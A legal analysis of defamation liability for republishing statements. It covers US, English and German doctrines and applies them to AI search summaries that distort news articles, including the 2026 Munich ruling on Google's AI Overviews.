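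Most courts that have considered neutral reportage have rejected it, though not by an overwhelming margin, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. New York's highest court is among them. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected it a year after *Edwards*, as the Superior Court of Pennsylvania (2002) noted in the Norton case. Appellate courts in Kentucky and Michigan also rejected it in the early 1980s. Federal trial courts in California and South Carolina accepted it later that decade. Some courts that accept it have loosened its conditions, so that the accuser may be any public figure, or anyone who is not anonymous, and the accused may be a private figure if the charge is a matter of public concern.

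The Media Law Resource Center's *The Neutral Reportage Doctrine* defends the privilege with hypothetical cases in which one well-known person makes an outrageous claim about another. It argues that good journalism would require publishing the claim, since its outrageousness is likely to be the story. Fox News's coverage of the 2020 election is an example used against the privilege. Dominion, a voting machine maker, sued over statements on Fox that Dominion had rigged the election, and Fox paid $787.5 million to settle after the judge rejected several of its main defences. In an article on the ruling, Timmons argues that the trend against neutral reportage helped to uphold the rule of law in that case.

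Castille's argument is persuasive when the accuser's identity is part of the news, but much weaker for an ordinary factual report. Listeners want to know whether the attorney general is looking into a business they might hire, and do not care that the Harbor Gazette in particular reported it. The roofing firm is also a private party. Even a court that followed *Edwards* strictly would probably find that the privilege did not cover the station, although a court that has loosened the conditions might consider the station's claim.

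### Reprinting a news agency's story

Newspapers have long filled many of their pages with unchecked stories from agencies such as the Associated Press. The Supreme Court of Florida gave them a defence against liability for this in *Layne v. Tribune Co.* (1933).

The case arose during Prohibition, when the Tampa Morning Tribune printed two agency dispatches from Washington about a congressman accused of possessing whiskey. The second, from Universal Service, reported that a grand jury had indicted the congressman and John Layne, "described as his secretary". The claim about Layne was false, and he sued for $15,000. A false report that someone was under indictment was ordinarily libel for which the law presumed malice and damage, so Layne expected to win without proving either.

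Chief Justice Davis accepted the general rule that repeating a libel counts as endorsing it, though he pointed out that older decisions had allowed people to repeat a slander if they kept to the same words and said where they had heard it. He thought it made no sense to presume endorsement when a newspaper printed news agency copy, because everyone knows that a local newspaper does not write the Washington dispatches it prints, and readers take them as the agency's work. He also thought that no newspaper could check every dispatch and still publish promptly.

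The court held that a newspaper is not liable merely for reproducing an apparently authentic dispatch from a "generally recognized reliable source of daily news", such as a reputable agency. A plaintiff can defeat the defence by showing that the newspaper was reckless or careless. The dispatch itself may be evidence of this if something in it should have prompted an editor to check before printing. Layne had not alleged recklessness or carelessness. The court left open that he could instead have sued by alleging and proving a specific loss.

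The defence covers reproduction. Davis described a newspaper that prints a dispatch as it arrived, acting as a "screen" for words somebody else wrote. A newspaper remained under the strict rule for anything its own staff wrote. On that reasoning, an error that an editor introduces while rewriting a dispatch counts as the staff's own writing.

Many states have adopted the wire service defence since 1933, although Pennsylvania's highest court has not ruled on it. But for the defence, Layne could have won without proving that anyone at the Tribune had been careless. Since *Gertz*, a private plaintiff suing over a matter of public concern has had to prove at least negligence anyway. In such cases, the defence now mainly establishes that reasonable care does not require an editor to verify a plausible story from a reputable agency. It also allows a judge to dismiss a weak claim early, as happened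 to Layne.

It is doubtful that a story from the Harbor Gazette qualifies. The words "generally recognized reliable source of daily news" might cover a major national newspaper, but Davis was thinking of organizations whose business is to supply other newspapers with copy. The station also wrote its own sentence. It would do better to argue that trusting the Gazette was reasonable, but that argument would fail if the firm had already sent the station proof of the mistake.

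### The English rules

English law has the same starting point, called the repetition rule. In the 1964 case *Lewis v Daily Telegraph*, Lord Reid said that repeating a libel is "just as bad as making the statement directly". The Court of Appeal explained in *Roberts v Gable* that if A defames B and C repeats the accusation, C cannot defend the claim by proving that A said it. C has to prove that the accusation is true, even if he named A as his source and believed him.

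The rule is harsher in England than in the United States because an English claimant generally does not have to prove that the publisher was at fault. The English rule still leaves some room for context. In a recent High Court case over an article in The Sun, the court emphasized that merely repeating an allegation does not automatically give an article the most damaging meaning, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Stephen Belafonte v News Group Newspapers*. The meaning is more serious if the publisher adopts the allegation.

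English law has a counterpart to the fair report privilege, which protects fair and accurate reports of Parliament and the courts. Statute extends similar protection to reports of various public meetings and company meetings. In *Curistan v Times Newspapers Ltd* (2008), summarized by the Inner Temple Library (2008), the Court of Appeal held that a newspaper does not necessarily lose its protection for a report of Parliament by adding other material to the same article. The repetition rule does not apply to the privileged passages.

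The English version of neutral reportage is called reportage. *Roberts v Gable* arose from a quarrel inside the British National Party (BNP) over £1,024 collected at a rally in 2003. One faction accused two men of stealing the money from the home of Christopher Roberts, a party organizer. The two men replied that Roberts had taken it, and that he and his brother Barry had then threatened to "kneecap, torture and kill" them and their families. Gerry Gable reported both sides in Searchlight, a magazine that campaigned against the far right. The brothers sued and lost, even though Gable had not contacted them and admitted at trial that he believed the charges against them.

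Lord Justice Ward explained that an article qualifies as reportage only if, read as a whole, it has the effect of reporting that people made the accusations, without putting them forward as true. A journalist who does that need not verify them. The subject must be of public interest, and the journalist loses the protection if he adopts the accusations or fails to report them fairly and neutrally. If he loses it, he must persuade the court that publishing was responsible even though he did not check them. The test is objective, so Gable's private belief did not defeat his defence. Ward hesitated over one line, in which Gable wrote that "perhaps" the police were now more interested in the brothers, but decided that it was sarcasm and did not endorse the accusations.

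This is broader than *Edwards* because the accuser need not be responsible or prominent, and the person accused need not be a public figure. The defence is narrow in other ways. The Daily Telegraph lost an earlier appeal over documents that its reporter had found in Baghdad and that it used against the politician George Galloway, because it had "adopted and embellished" their contents. In a later appeal, according to the Law Gazette, the court held that books about police corruption were a long way from reportage. Lord Justice Sedley warned in *Roberts v Gable* that courts should treat the defence restrictively, because it modifies the repetition rule.

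Parliament then put the idea into section 4 of the *Defamation Act 2013*, which protects a publisher who shows that the statement was on a matter of public interest and that he reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. A court would normally consider whether he had tried to check the facts, but under subsection (3) it must disregard a failure to check if the statement was part of "an accurate and impartial account" of a dispute in which the claimant was involved. The *Defamation Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* describe this as the core of reportage, and add that the court must also disregard a failure to ask the claimant for comment. The publisher must still show that he held the belief and that it was reasonable.

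The radio station would struggle here as well. The Gazette reported as fact that an official was reviewing complaints, rather than describing a dispute between the roofing firm and an accuser, and the station passed that on. The firm's denial in the article helps a little, but if the station had left it out, it would have trouble calling its account impartial.

The table shows how each protection would apply to someone who repeats an ordinary news article. It omits the basic American requirement of fault, which applies with or without these protections.

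| Protection | What the repeater must do | Does an ordinary news article count as a protected source? |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor rule (US) | Only deliver or transmit the material, without knowing or having reason to know that it is defamatory | Yes, for selling or lending the newspaper, but not for retelling the story |
| Fair report privilege (US) | Make clear that the account draws on an official proceeding or document, or a public meeting, and report it fairly and accurately | No, though the official act that the article describes may count |
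| Neutral reportage (US, where courts accept it) | Report accurately and without endorsement a newsworthy charge by a responsible, prominent organization against a public figure | Rarely, because the interest must lie in who made the charge |
| Wire service defence (US, in many states) | Reproduce a dispatch from a reputable agency without carelessness and with nothing in it that calls for checking | Agency stories do; a local newspaper's own reporting probably does not |
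| Reportage (England, section 4(3)) | Give an accurate and impartial account of a dispute involving the claimant, reasonably believing that publication is in the public interest | Only if the repeater is reporting such a dispute |

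## How far can a summary depart from its source before the law treats it as false?

Every summary changes its source's wording and leaves things out, so judges can't treat each difference as an error. They have developed two tests for human writers. In an ordinary defamation case, a court compares the statement with the facts. When a publisher relies on the fair report privilege, which protects fair accounts of official proceedings, the court compares the account with the proceeding or document it describes.

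### Comparing the statement with the facts

Under the doctrine of substantial truth, a court treats a statement as true despite small errors if "the substance, the gist, the sting" of the accusation is accurate. The sting is the part that hurts the plaintiff's reputation. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted a common formula under which a statement is false only if it would affect a reader's mind differently from the truth. If the Harbor Gazette reports that the attorney general has received 40 complaints about the roofing firm and the real number is 38, the firm has no claim over the difference.

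The result can depend on which reader the court has in mind. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same formula in *Air Wisconsin v. Hoeper* (2014), after an airline told federal security officials that one of its pilots might be armed. According to FordHarrison's *Airline Management Newsletter* (2014), the pilot did not dispute those words but argued that the airline should have added that it had no reason to think he was carrying his gun. The Court held that any errors were immaterial because they would not have changed a security officer's response. In a defamation case, however, the Court wrote that judges assessing an error "care whether it affects the subject's reputation in the community" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2014). For the roofing firm, that community includes homeowners deciding whom to hire.

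### Comparing the account with its source

Judge Posner explained the test for a fair report in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation v. Walter Jacobson and CBS, Inc* (1983). In 1975 a market-research firm advised the advertising agency for Viceroy cigarettes to present smoking to the young as an illicit pleasure, like "pot", wine, beer and sex. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described this advice in a 1981 report and wrote that Viceroy's manufacturer, Brown & Williamson, had adopted many of the ideas. The company maintained that it had rejected the strategy and that the strategy was the main reason it had fired the agency.

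Walter Jacobson, a Chicago television commentator, told viewers about an FTC report. He attributed consultants' words to Viceroy, implied that the "young smokers" were children, and dropped the qualification "considering some legal constraints". He also didn't say how old the advice was, while the screen showed recent Viceroy advertisements. Posner accepted that any summary gives a somewhat different impression from the original, but considered a summary unfair when it carries a "greater sting" than the full document would have for a careful reader. The appeals court revived the suit because a jury could find that Jacobson's broadcast was unfair in this way, and a jury trial followed (Bauer, 1987, *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation v. Walter Jacobson and CBS, Inc*). New York judges use similar wording. In a 2016 case quoted by the New York Appellate Digest, a newspaper won because its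 language did not suggest "more serious conduct" than the official account did.

In *Howell v. The Enterprise Publishing Company, LLC*, Justice Cordy (2010) distinguished reports that are inaccurate about what happened from reports that are unfair because the writer's choice of words and emphasis misrepresents it. James Howell ran the sewer department in a Massachusetts town, which fired him over images on his work computers. A local newspaper wrote "porn" where the official charge had "of a pornographic nature", and the court found that close enough. But the newspaper also reported that officials had upheld a conflict-of-interest charge against him, which they had not. The court compared that mistake to confusing an acquittal with a conviction and refused to protect it. Howell still lost because he was a public figure and had no evidence that the reporters had been reckless.

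A summary can misreport its source and still be true. Suppose the Gazette reports a review, but the AI summary reports a lawsuit. If the attorney general sued the firm an hour before the homeowner's search, the summary is true and the firm has no defamation claim. A summary can also be false even though it faithfully repeats its source, as when the Gazette article named the wrong firm.

Texas courts also use the comparison with the source to decide whether a report of official proceedings is true. In *KBMT Operating Co., LLC v. Toledo*, a television station had reported that the state medical board disciplined a pediatrician over sexual contact with a patient. The pediatrician complained that viewers would assume the patient was a child, when he was a 60-year-old man with whom she had had a long relationship. The Texas Supreme Court noted that the board's website did not give his age. It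 measured the broadcast against the board's proceedings, not against outside information, and ruled for the station. Under the republication rule, however, courts measure an AI summary of a newspaper article against the underlying facts rather than the article.

### *Masson* and the altered quotations

Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, became projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives in 1980. He grew disillusioned with Freudian psychology and lost the job soon after presenting his own theories in a lecture. Janet Malcolm interviewed him for The New Yorker, which published her article in 1983. The article quoted him at length, and one reviewer thought his own words exposed him as "a grandiose egotist". Masson sued, saying that he had never spoken many of the quoted words.

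Six passages reached the Supreme Court. None matched anything in more than 40 hours of tape, although Malcolm said she had taken notes of unrecorded conversations. In the most famous passage, Masson says that Anna Freud and Kurt Eissler, the head of the archives, enjoyed his company in private but treated him "like an intellectual gigolo". On tape, he had said he was "much too junior within the hierarchy" for important analysts to be seen with him. In another passage, he plans to turn Anna Freud's house into a place of "sex, women, fun". On tape, he praised Freud's library and, at another point, looked forward to great parties there. Malcolm also quoted him predicting that other analysts would call him the greatest since Freud. On tape, he made large claims for his theories but did not make that prediction.

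The lower courts ruled for Malcolm because they found the quotations either substantially true or rational interpretations of what Masson had said. Masson wanted a much stricter rule, under which a writer who knowingly changes anything beyond grammar and syntax has published a knowing falsehood. Justice Kennedy rejected both positions. He reasoned that reporters reconstruct speech from notes, that even a taped conversation needs punctuation and editing, and that a word-for-word quotation can mislead out of context. He saw no way to distinguish tidying from other changes except by whether the meaning changes. An altered quotation therefore counts as false only if the alteration causes "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement".

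Five of the six passages could meet that test. The exception was Masson's explanation for adopting the name Moussaieff. He said he "just liked it", Malcolm quoted him as saying "it sounded better", and the Court thought the difference trivial. Another small change in wording was serious for a scholar. Masson had ended a lecture by calling psychoanalysis sterile, and Malcolm quoted him as saying he did not know why he had put the remark in, although on tape he said he had put it in because he believed it. In the last passage, Eissler had urged Masson to keep quiet about his dismissal because silence was honorable, would save face and might get him his job back. Malcolm kept only the appeal to honor, so Masson appeared to reject honorable conduct.

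Kennedy considered quotation marks especially dangerous because they lead readers to believe they are reading the speaker's own words, not a writer's interpretation. A false quotation can do harm by asserting something untrue, as when an official appears to admit to a conviction he never had. It can also make the speaker look bad even if its content is true. Kennedy's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had invented it, Lennon could have had a claim whether or not the Beatles were more popular. The lower courts' allowance for rational interpretation therefore did not apply to quotations that a reasonable reader would take as verbatim.

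Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, thought the majority too lenient. On the evidence the Court had to accept, Malcolm knew that Masson had not said these words, and White considered that a knowing falsehood regardless of how much the meaning changed. A writer who is unsure of the wording can leave out the quotation marks. Under the majority's rule, White wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". Masson eventually lost. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the second of two juries found some statements false and one defamatory, but did not find recklessness.

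This rule excuses some of the errors that journalists counted against chatbots in the EBU and BBC study. Perplexity badly misquoted a union leader when it changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions", but the meaning hardly changed. White's objection is still stronger against software than it was against Malcolm. Kennedy's leniency reflected the difficulty of turning speech into print, and a retrieval system that quotes an article already has the printed text. Kennedy also counted it against Malcolm that she could have checked her quotations, since she had the tapes and no urgent deadline. An AI system answers in seconds, but checking a quotation against a fetched page is a simple text comparison.

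### *Pape* and the missing "alleged"

In 1961 the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights published *Justice*, a volume on police violence. One passage summarized a lawsuit by James Monroe, a Black man from Chicago. He alleged that thirteen officers led by Frank Pape, the deputy chief of detectives, had broken into his apartment before dawn and forced him and his wife to stand naked at gunpoint, and that Pape had struck him with a flashlight. Time magazine quoted the summary at length without the word "alleged", so its readers would have taken Monroe's accusations for the commission's findings. Time's writer and researcher both knew the word was missing. Pape sued for libel, and officers who had taken part in the raid testified that nothing like this had happened. A jury in Monroe's suit had already found Pape liable and awarded Monroe $8,000.

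In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Time, Inc. v. Pape* (1971), Pape had to prove actual malice because he was a public official. Justice Stewart concluded that he could not, because the commission had been so unclear about what it believed. The commission cautioned that it had not conclusively determined who was right in any of the incidents, but it introduced them as "11 typical cases of police brutality", under a heading about unlawful police violence, and offered no other evidence for its finding that brutality was a serious national problem. Time had adopted "one of a number of possible rational interpretations" of a document that "bristled with ambiguities", which might have been a mistake but was not a knowing or reckless falsehood.

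Stewart worried that sending such a case to a jury would punish errors of interpretation more severely than errors of fact. He also limited the ruling to this document and warned writers not to treat "alleged" as superfluous. He recognized that the apparent backing of an official body harmed Pape, as well as the publication of Monroe's accusations. He thought it might not be difficult to judge whether a report is true when its source states something flatly, such as that police have arrested a man. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that the Court should not have re-examined evidence that was for the jury to weigh.

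Judges have since disagreed over how broadly to apply the idea. In *Costello v. Ocean County Observer* (1994), Justice O'Hern of the New Jersey Supreme Court relied on *Pape* to argue that courts should be lenient towards newspapers that misstate the gist of legal proceedings. His colleagues agreed with him on the result but took a stricter view of the privilege.

### Can software interpret an ambiguous document?

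A developer whose system drops the word "alleged" could cite *Pape*. Part of Stewart's reasoning would apply, because the source document is equally ambiguous whether a person or an AI system summarizes it. A court can ask whether a careful reader could have understood the commission's report the way the AI summary presents it. It would be odd for the answer to depend on whether that reading appeared in a magazine or on a search page.

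The rest of the reasoning in *Pape* depends on testimony from Time's staff, because Pape had to show what someone at the magazine knew or doubted. The writer testified that the context had convinced him the commission believed Monroe. The researcher had read newspaper stories and two dispatches from Time's Chicago correspondent, one of which presented the raid as fact. When a language model drops "alleged", usually nobody at the company has read the document or chosen an interpretation of it. Asking the model for its reasons afterwards would only produce more generated text. If a public official sues, the developer may not need *Pape* at all, since the official would struggle to prove actual malice.

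The roofing firm would normally have to prove only negligence, so the issue would be whether the developer had taken reasonable care to stop its system from dropping qualifiers. Tests could help to answer that. If the system also drops "alleged" from court reports where the word clearly matters, then it reached a plausible reading of the ambiguous document by luck, and that reading is not evidence that the developer took care.

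Stewart's allowance was also meant to stop writers from censoring themselves for fear of a jury. Developers facing liability might likewise block summaries of any report that criticizes the police, and the public would know less. But they could more easily make the system keep the qualifier or quote the sentence. I would therefore keep the allowance but limit it to sources that a careful reader could take in more than one way, excluding clear sentences that the system has reworded.

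### Five summaries of the same Gazette article

Suppose the Gazette's article, which includes the firm's denial, is true. The table grades five possible AI summaries of it. The right-hand column uses the fair report test because it is the most developed legal test of whether a summary is faithful, although it was not made for accounts of newspaper articles.

| What the homeowner reads | Compared with the facts | Compared with the article |
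|---|---|---|
| The attorney general is looking into complaints about the firm, which denies wrongdoing | True | Fair |
| The attorney general is looking into complaints about the firm | True | Probably fair |
| The attorney general is suing the firm | False | Harsher |
| The attorney general said, "This firm has cheated homeowners for years" | False | Harsher |
| The attorney general is looking into complaints about another roofer, which the summary names | False | Harsher for the other roofer |

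The close paraphrase passes both tests. In *Howell*, the court treated a report of an official investigation as a statement of fact about the investigation, not as a repetition of the allegations behind it. The paraphrase could lose its protection if the system added material from elsewhere, such as angry customer reviews. *Moreno v. Crookston Times Printing Co* (Justice Anderson, 2000) concerned a newspaper that had reported an accusation made against a police officer at a city council meeting. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the article had three paragraphs on the accusation and six on the newspaper's own follow-up, and the newspaper could lose the privilege if the follow-up made the accusation more believable.

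Leaving out the denial is the hardest of the five to grade. The remaining sentence is true, and a fair report need not be exhaustive, but an omission can make an accurate report unfair. In a later case, *Schiavone Construction Co. v. Time, Inc.*, a Time reporter had learned of an FBI memo stating that a construction company's name appeared in files on the disappearance of the union leader Jimmy Hoffa. The memo added that none of these mentions suggested "any criminality, or organized crime associations", but the reporter left that out because he did not believe it. Judge Becker (1988) held that the omission was so unfair that the magazine had forfeited any fair report privilege, and that no jury was needed to decide the point.

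Omitting the roofing firm's denial matters less than omitting the FBI's clearance. Most readers expect an accused business to deny wrongdoing, and the denial does not change what the attorney general is doing. The law would probably treat the summary as false if the Gazette had reported that the attorney general had found no evidence against the firm and the system had left that out.

Changing "reviewing complaints" to "suing" fails both tests, and Wolf River's suit against Google concerns a similar claim. The developer's best argument is that a nervous homeowner would avoid the firm either way. It could cite an older Massachusetts case, discussed by Cordy, in which the court excused a broadcaster for reporting that a man had been charged with murder when police had only arrested him on suspicion of it. But an arrest for murder is already a grave step, whereas any unhappy customer can send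 the attorney general a complaint. A lawsuit means the attorney general has examined the matter and decided to act. In a comparable example from the Digital Media Law Project's *Fair Report Privilege*, a report would lose protection if it said the defendant deliberately burned down the house when the witness had said the defendant accidentally dropped a match. The allowance in *Pape* does not help the developer either, because "reviewing complaints" is not ambiguous.

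Judges can disagree in closer cases. A Texas television station reported that a medical board had disciplined a doctor named Neely for taking or using dangerous drugs. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Texas Supreme Court reinstates libel lawsuit*, the majority would not rule as a matter of law that this was a fair account, but three dissenting justices considered the broadcast substantially true.

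The invented quotation counts as false because it turns an open review into an official's verdict. *Masson* mostly concerned words falsely attributed to the plaintiff, but Kennedy also considered the "gigolo" passage as a false report of Eissler's opinion, and noted that a respected colleague's judgment could be just as damaging. An attorney general's opinion of a roofer carries similar weight. Because the sentence appears in quotation marks, the developer also can't defend it as an interpretation of the article. But if the system had invented the quotation "We are reviewing complaints", the firm would have no libel claim, because the meaning matches the truth, even though the system would still have fabricated evidence. The attorney general might have a separate claim over the harsher quotation, since it makes a public official appear to have prejudged a case, but would have to prove actual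 malice.

A summary that names the wrong roofer accuses a business the article never accused, so any sting is greater than the original's. The accuracy of every other word does not help the developer, because the attorney general is not reviewing complaints about that business. The wrongly named roofer must also show that readers would understand the summary to be about it. That is easy if the summary gives its full name and address, and harder if several local roofers share the name. Jacobson's broadcast mentioned only Viceroy, never Brown & Williamson, but CBS did not deny that viewers would know which company he meant.

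## Is an AI summary the company's own statement or someone else's?

When a radio station retells a Harbor Gazette story, nobody disputes that the station made the statement. But when an AI summarizes the story, its developer can argue that other people's websites supplied the information and the software only condensed it. In the United States, this argument could end a case before the court considers whether the summary was false, because a federal statute, Section 230, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Two German courts considered a similar argument within a week of each other in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions.

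### How Section 230 works

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly in response to a New York ruling from the year before. The online service Prodigy had advertised that it removed offensive posts from its message boards. The judge held that this made Prodigy the publisher of whatever it left up, including an anonymous post that accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. If Prodigy had removed nothing, it would have faced only the more lenient rule that applies to bookshops.

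The statute displaces the republication rule for online services that meet three conditions:

1. The defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", which includes practically any website or search engine.
2. The claim would treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the statement, as defamation claims do.
3. The information came from "another information content provider".

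An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The words "in part" mean that one statement can have two providers. A company that helped create a defamatory sentence is not protected merely because someone else helped too.

Section 230 strongly protects a service when the information came from someone else. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an unknown user posted advertisements for T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and sued AOL for being slow to remove the posts. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protects a service even after it has been told about a defamatory post. If an AI summary counts as somebody else's information, a developer could ignore proof from the roofing firm that the summary is false.

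Courts usually decide whether a company is partly responsible by applying a test from the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them. Users had to choose answers from menus about their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, which fair housing groups argued was illegal discrimination. Chief Judge Kozinski wrote that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". Roommates.com had written the questions, required answers and used them to filter listings, so it had no immunity for those acts. It kept its immunity for an open comments box, where some users had volunteered discriminatory preferences. The company eventually won on other grounds, because the court held that the housing law did not apply to choosing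 a roommate.

Kozinski illustrated the test with edits to a user's message. A website that corrects the message's spelling or trims it for length remains immune. But if the message says that a named person "did not steal the artwork" and the website deletes "not", the website has created the libel and loses its immunity.

### A search result that joined two court cases

The closest older case to an AI Overview is the Sixth Circuit's *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). Colin O'Kroley sued for $19.2 trillion after he searched Google for his own name and found a result whose preview text, or snippet, ran the words "indecency with a child" into the title of a lawsuit he had brought over something else. The result linked to a list of Texas court decisions in which his case came directly after one about child indecency, and Google's software had taken the snippet from the end of one entry and the start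 of the next. Anyone who opened the page could see that the cases were unrelated.

O'Kroley lost. Judge Sutton reasoned that Google had only made automatic changes of the kind publishers routinely make, such as removing spaces and altering the font, and had not materially contributed to whatever made the text unlawful. Google kept its immunity even though it left the result up after O'Kroley complained.

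The ruling is generous to Google, because the Texas page did not connect O'Kroley with the offense, and readers could think it did only because of where Google's software cut the text. But every word of the snippet came from the page, in the same order, whereas an AI Overview can contain words that appear on no page.

### When the software writes new sentences

When an AI summary changes the Gazette's "is reviewing complaints" to "has sued", no one else has provided the harmful statement. The change is like Judge Kozinski's example of a website operator who makes a user's message libelous by deleting the word "not". The developer would find it very hard to show that its system had not materially contributed to the libel.

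Volokh argued in a 2023 article that Section 230 does not protect AI output, because a developer is at least partly responsible for creating text that its own program composed. The statute's two main sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. Justice Gorsuch suggested the same at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing on YouTube's recommendations, saying that AI can write poetry and polemics, which goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content".

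Gorsuch was alluding to Section 230's definitions, which help the developer more than his remark suggests. The statute lists software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" among the services it protects, and "digest" can mean "summarize." But the definition only determines who may claim immunity. A company whose software digests content must still show that the information came from someone else.

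The best argument for immunity is that a close paraphrase still carries someone else's information. The Gazette supplied the accusation, and the developer changed only the wording. *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google* (2019) gives this some support. Locksmiths complained that search engines had taken vague or false addresses from fraudulent competitors' websites and turned them into precise pins on a map. Although no website had supplied the pins, the D.C. Circuit held that the companies were immune because the pins were other people's information, automatically translated into another form.

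The Fourth Circuit's *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022) shows the limits of that reasoning. The company sold background reports compiled from public records. The plaintiffs alleged that it had replaced details of criminal charges with its own misleading summaries. The court had to accept the allegations as true at that early stage, and it held that, if they were, the company had contributed materially to the inaccuracy. The case involved credit-reporting law rather than defamation, but it concerned summaries that changed the meaning of real documents.

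Volokh's argument and the *Roommates.com* test therefore both deny the developer immunity for a distorted summary. They differ when the summary is faithful. On Volokh's argument, the developer still has no immunity, because its system composed the text. Under the *Roommates.com* test, the developer is immune if someone else supplied the part that makes the text unlawful, as when the Gazette named the wrong roofer and the summary repeated the name.

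Section 230 immunity is easiest to defend when the system has fetched the article and links to it, since the developer can point to another provider as the source of the claim. It is much harder to defend when the model wrote from its training, because the developer may be unable to identify any page that contained the claim. Courts may also hesitate to protect a system that reads several pages and composes an answer, because some of them associate immunity with passivity. In a July 2025 case about reposted newspaper articles, a Texas appeals court described the statute as protecting an entity that "merely passively permits" publication, according to *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

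No American appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers AI summaries. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 when it moved to dismiss Mark Walters's suit. In July 2026, Judge Adams allowed Starbuck's claims against Google to proceed. The judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the novel AI questions for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to exclude generative AI from Section 230 stalled in 2023, and Congress does not appear to have settled the question since.

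Section 230 has become less useful to defendants in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. In August 2026, in litigation against social media companies, the court held that the statute is a defense to liability, not an immunity from being sued. A judge can still dismiss a case under Section 230, but a company that loses that argument will ordinarily have to wait until the case is over to appeal. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, object that the statute's main value was ending weak cases as early as possible.

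### The Munich publishers

German law has no equivalent of Section 230, but its highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, has long limited the liability of search engines. In case 26 O 869/26, Munich Regional Court I (2026) had to decide whether those limits apply to AI Overviews. One plaintiff was a publishing house with an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The other was its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond.

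On January 20, 2026, a Google search for "Verlagshaus24" and "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam") produced an AI Overview. Google's autocomplete had suggested the second word. The overview began, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". It described subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent changes of name, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A search on January 26 produced different wording and a new accusation that customers received unexpected bills for "Premium Gold Packages" after supposed telephone calls.

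None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies that Google's system had confused them with. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about another business, and the warning did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter by post and email on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. The lawyers then used the form, but another search on February 10 still returned a similar overview. Google asked for more information on February 24. At some point, the system also began to produce overviews with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm, so it was evidently able to give a correct answer.

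The publishers sought an injunction rather than damages, and a claimant seeking this kind of order does not have to prove fault (LG München I, 2026, official German text). But German law distinguishes between someone who directly interferes with another's rights and someone who merely contributes to the interference. A search engine that lists other people's pages usually falls into the second group and has to act only after receiving specific notice of an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule should apply to AI Overviews.

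### Why the court called the overview Google's own content

The court first considered the text Google's system had produced, which went beyond links and extracts. It included the answer "Yes", grouped the accusations under headings that came from none of the sources, and gave readers instructions. The court held Google responsible for the results because Google had introduced the system and was the only party able to influence its algorithms.

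The judges put the most weight on the statements that appeared in none of the linked pages. Nobody else had made those statements, so they could not be other people's content.

Google relied on two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice. In 2018 that court declined to make search engines check pages before listing them, because people need search engines to find their way through the data online, and because a search engine has no contact with the people who write the pages. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews. Ordinary links already make the internet usable, so an AI Overview is helpful but not essential, and Google can compare its summary with the pages it used without contacting anyone. Google asserted at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but did not explain why.

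In its 2013 autocomplete decision, the Federal Court of Justice accepted that suggested search terms were Google's own content but required Google to act only after learning of a violation. The Munich judges thought an AI Overview goes further than autocomplete because it gives the user an answer instead of suggesting a question. They did not decide whether Google's duty to check an overview should begin only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice. However, they refused to limit that duty to obvious violations.

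Their last reason was that the publishers might otherwise have had no remedy. The publishers could not sue the linked websites over claims those sites had never made. If Google had to correct only obvious errors, the publishers could have held nobody responsible for a falsehood that took some investigation to expose.

The European Union's Digital Services Act exempts services that store other people's material from liability for illegal content they do not know about. The judges held that this exemption did not protect Google either, because the company was doing more than storing material. They added that the Act in any case lets national courts order a service to stop a violation.

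### Checking the links, and free speech

Google also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but gave it little weight. German press law already protects people against a misleading front page even if the article inside would correct the impression, because some readers see only the front page. The judges reasoned that an AI Overview is also complete in itself, and the ones in this case gave no indication that they might be unreliable. They pointed out that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. This is persuasive as a response to Google, which was relying on both the feature's usefulness and its known unreliability.

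The free speech argument was harder to dismiss. The court classified the statement that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion, and German constitutional law protects even unreasonable opinions. The court accepted that Google, a foreign company, could in principle claim that protection. But an algorithm had produced the opinion, which did not express anybody's conviction, so the court saw the overview as mainly a commercial activity. More importantly, the opinion rested on a false claim that the publishers were connected with the other companies. The publishers' trade association had denied that connection in an affidavit, and Google had no substantial evidence to the contrary.

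Google had to prove the truth of damaging factual claims, such as the claim that the publishers failed to unlock digital content that customers had paid for. It produced critical customer reviews, but the judges did not accept reviews by unknown people as proof.

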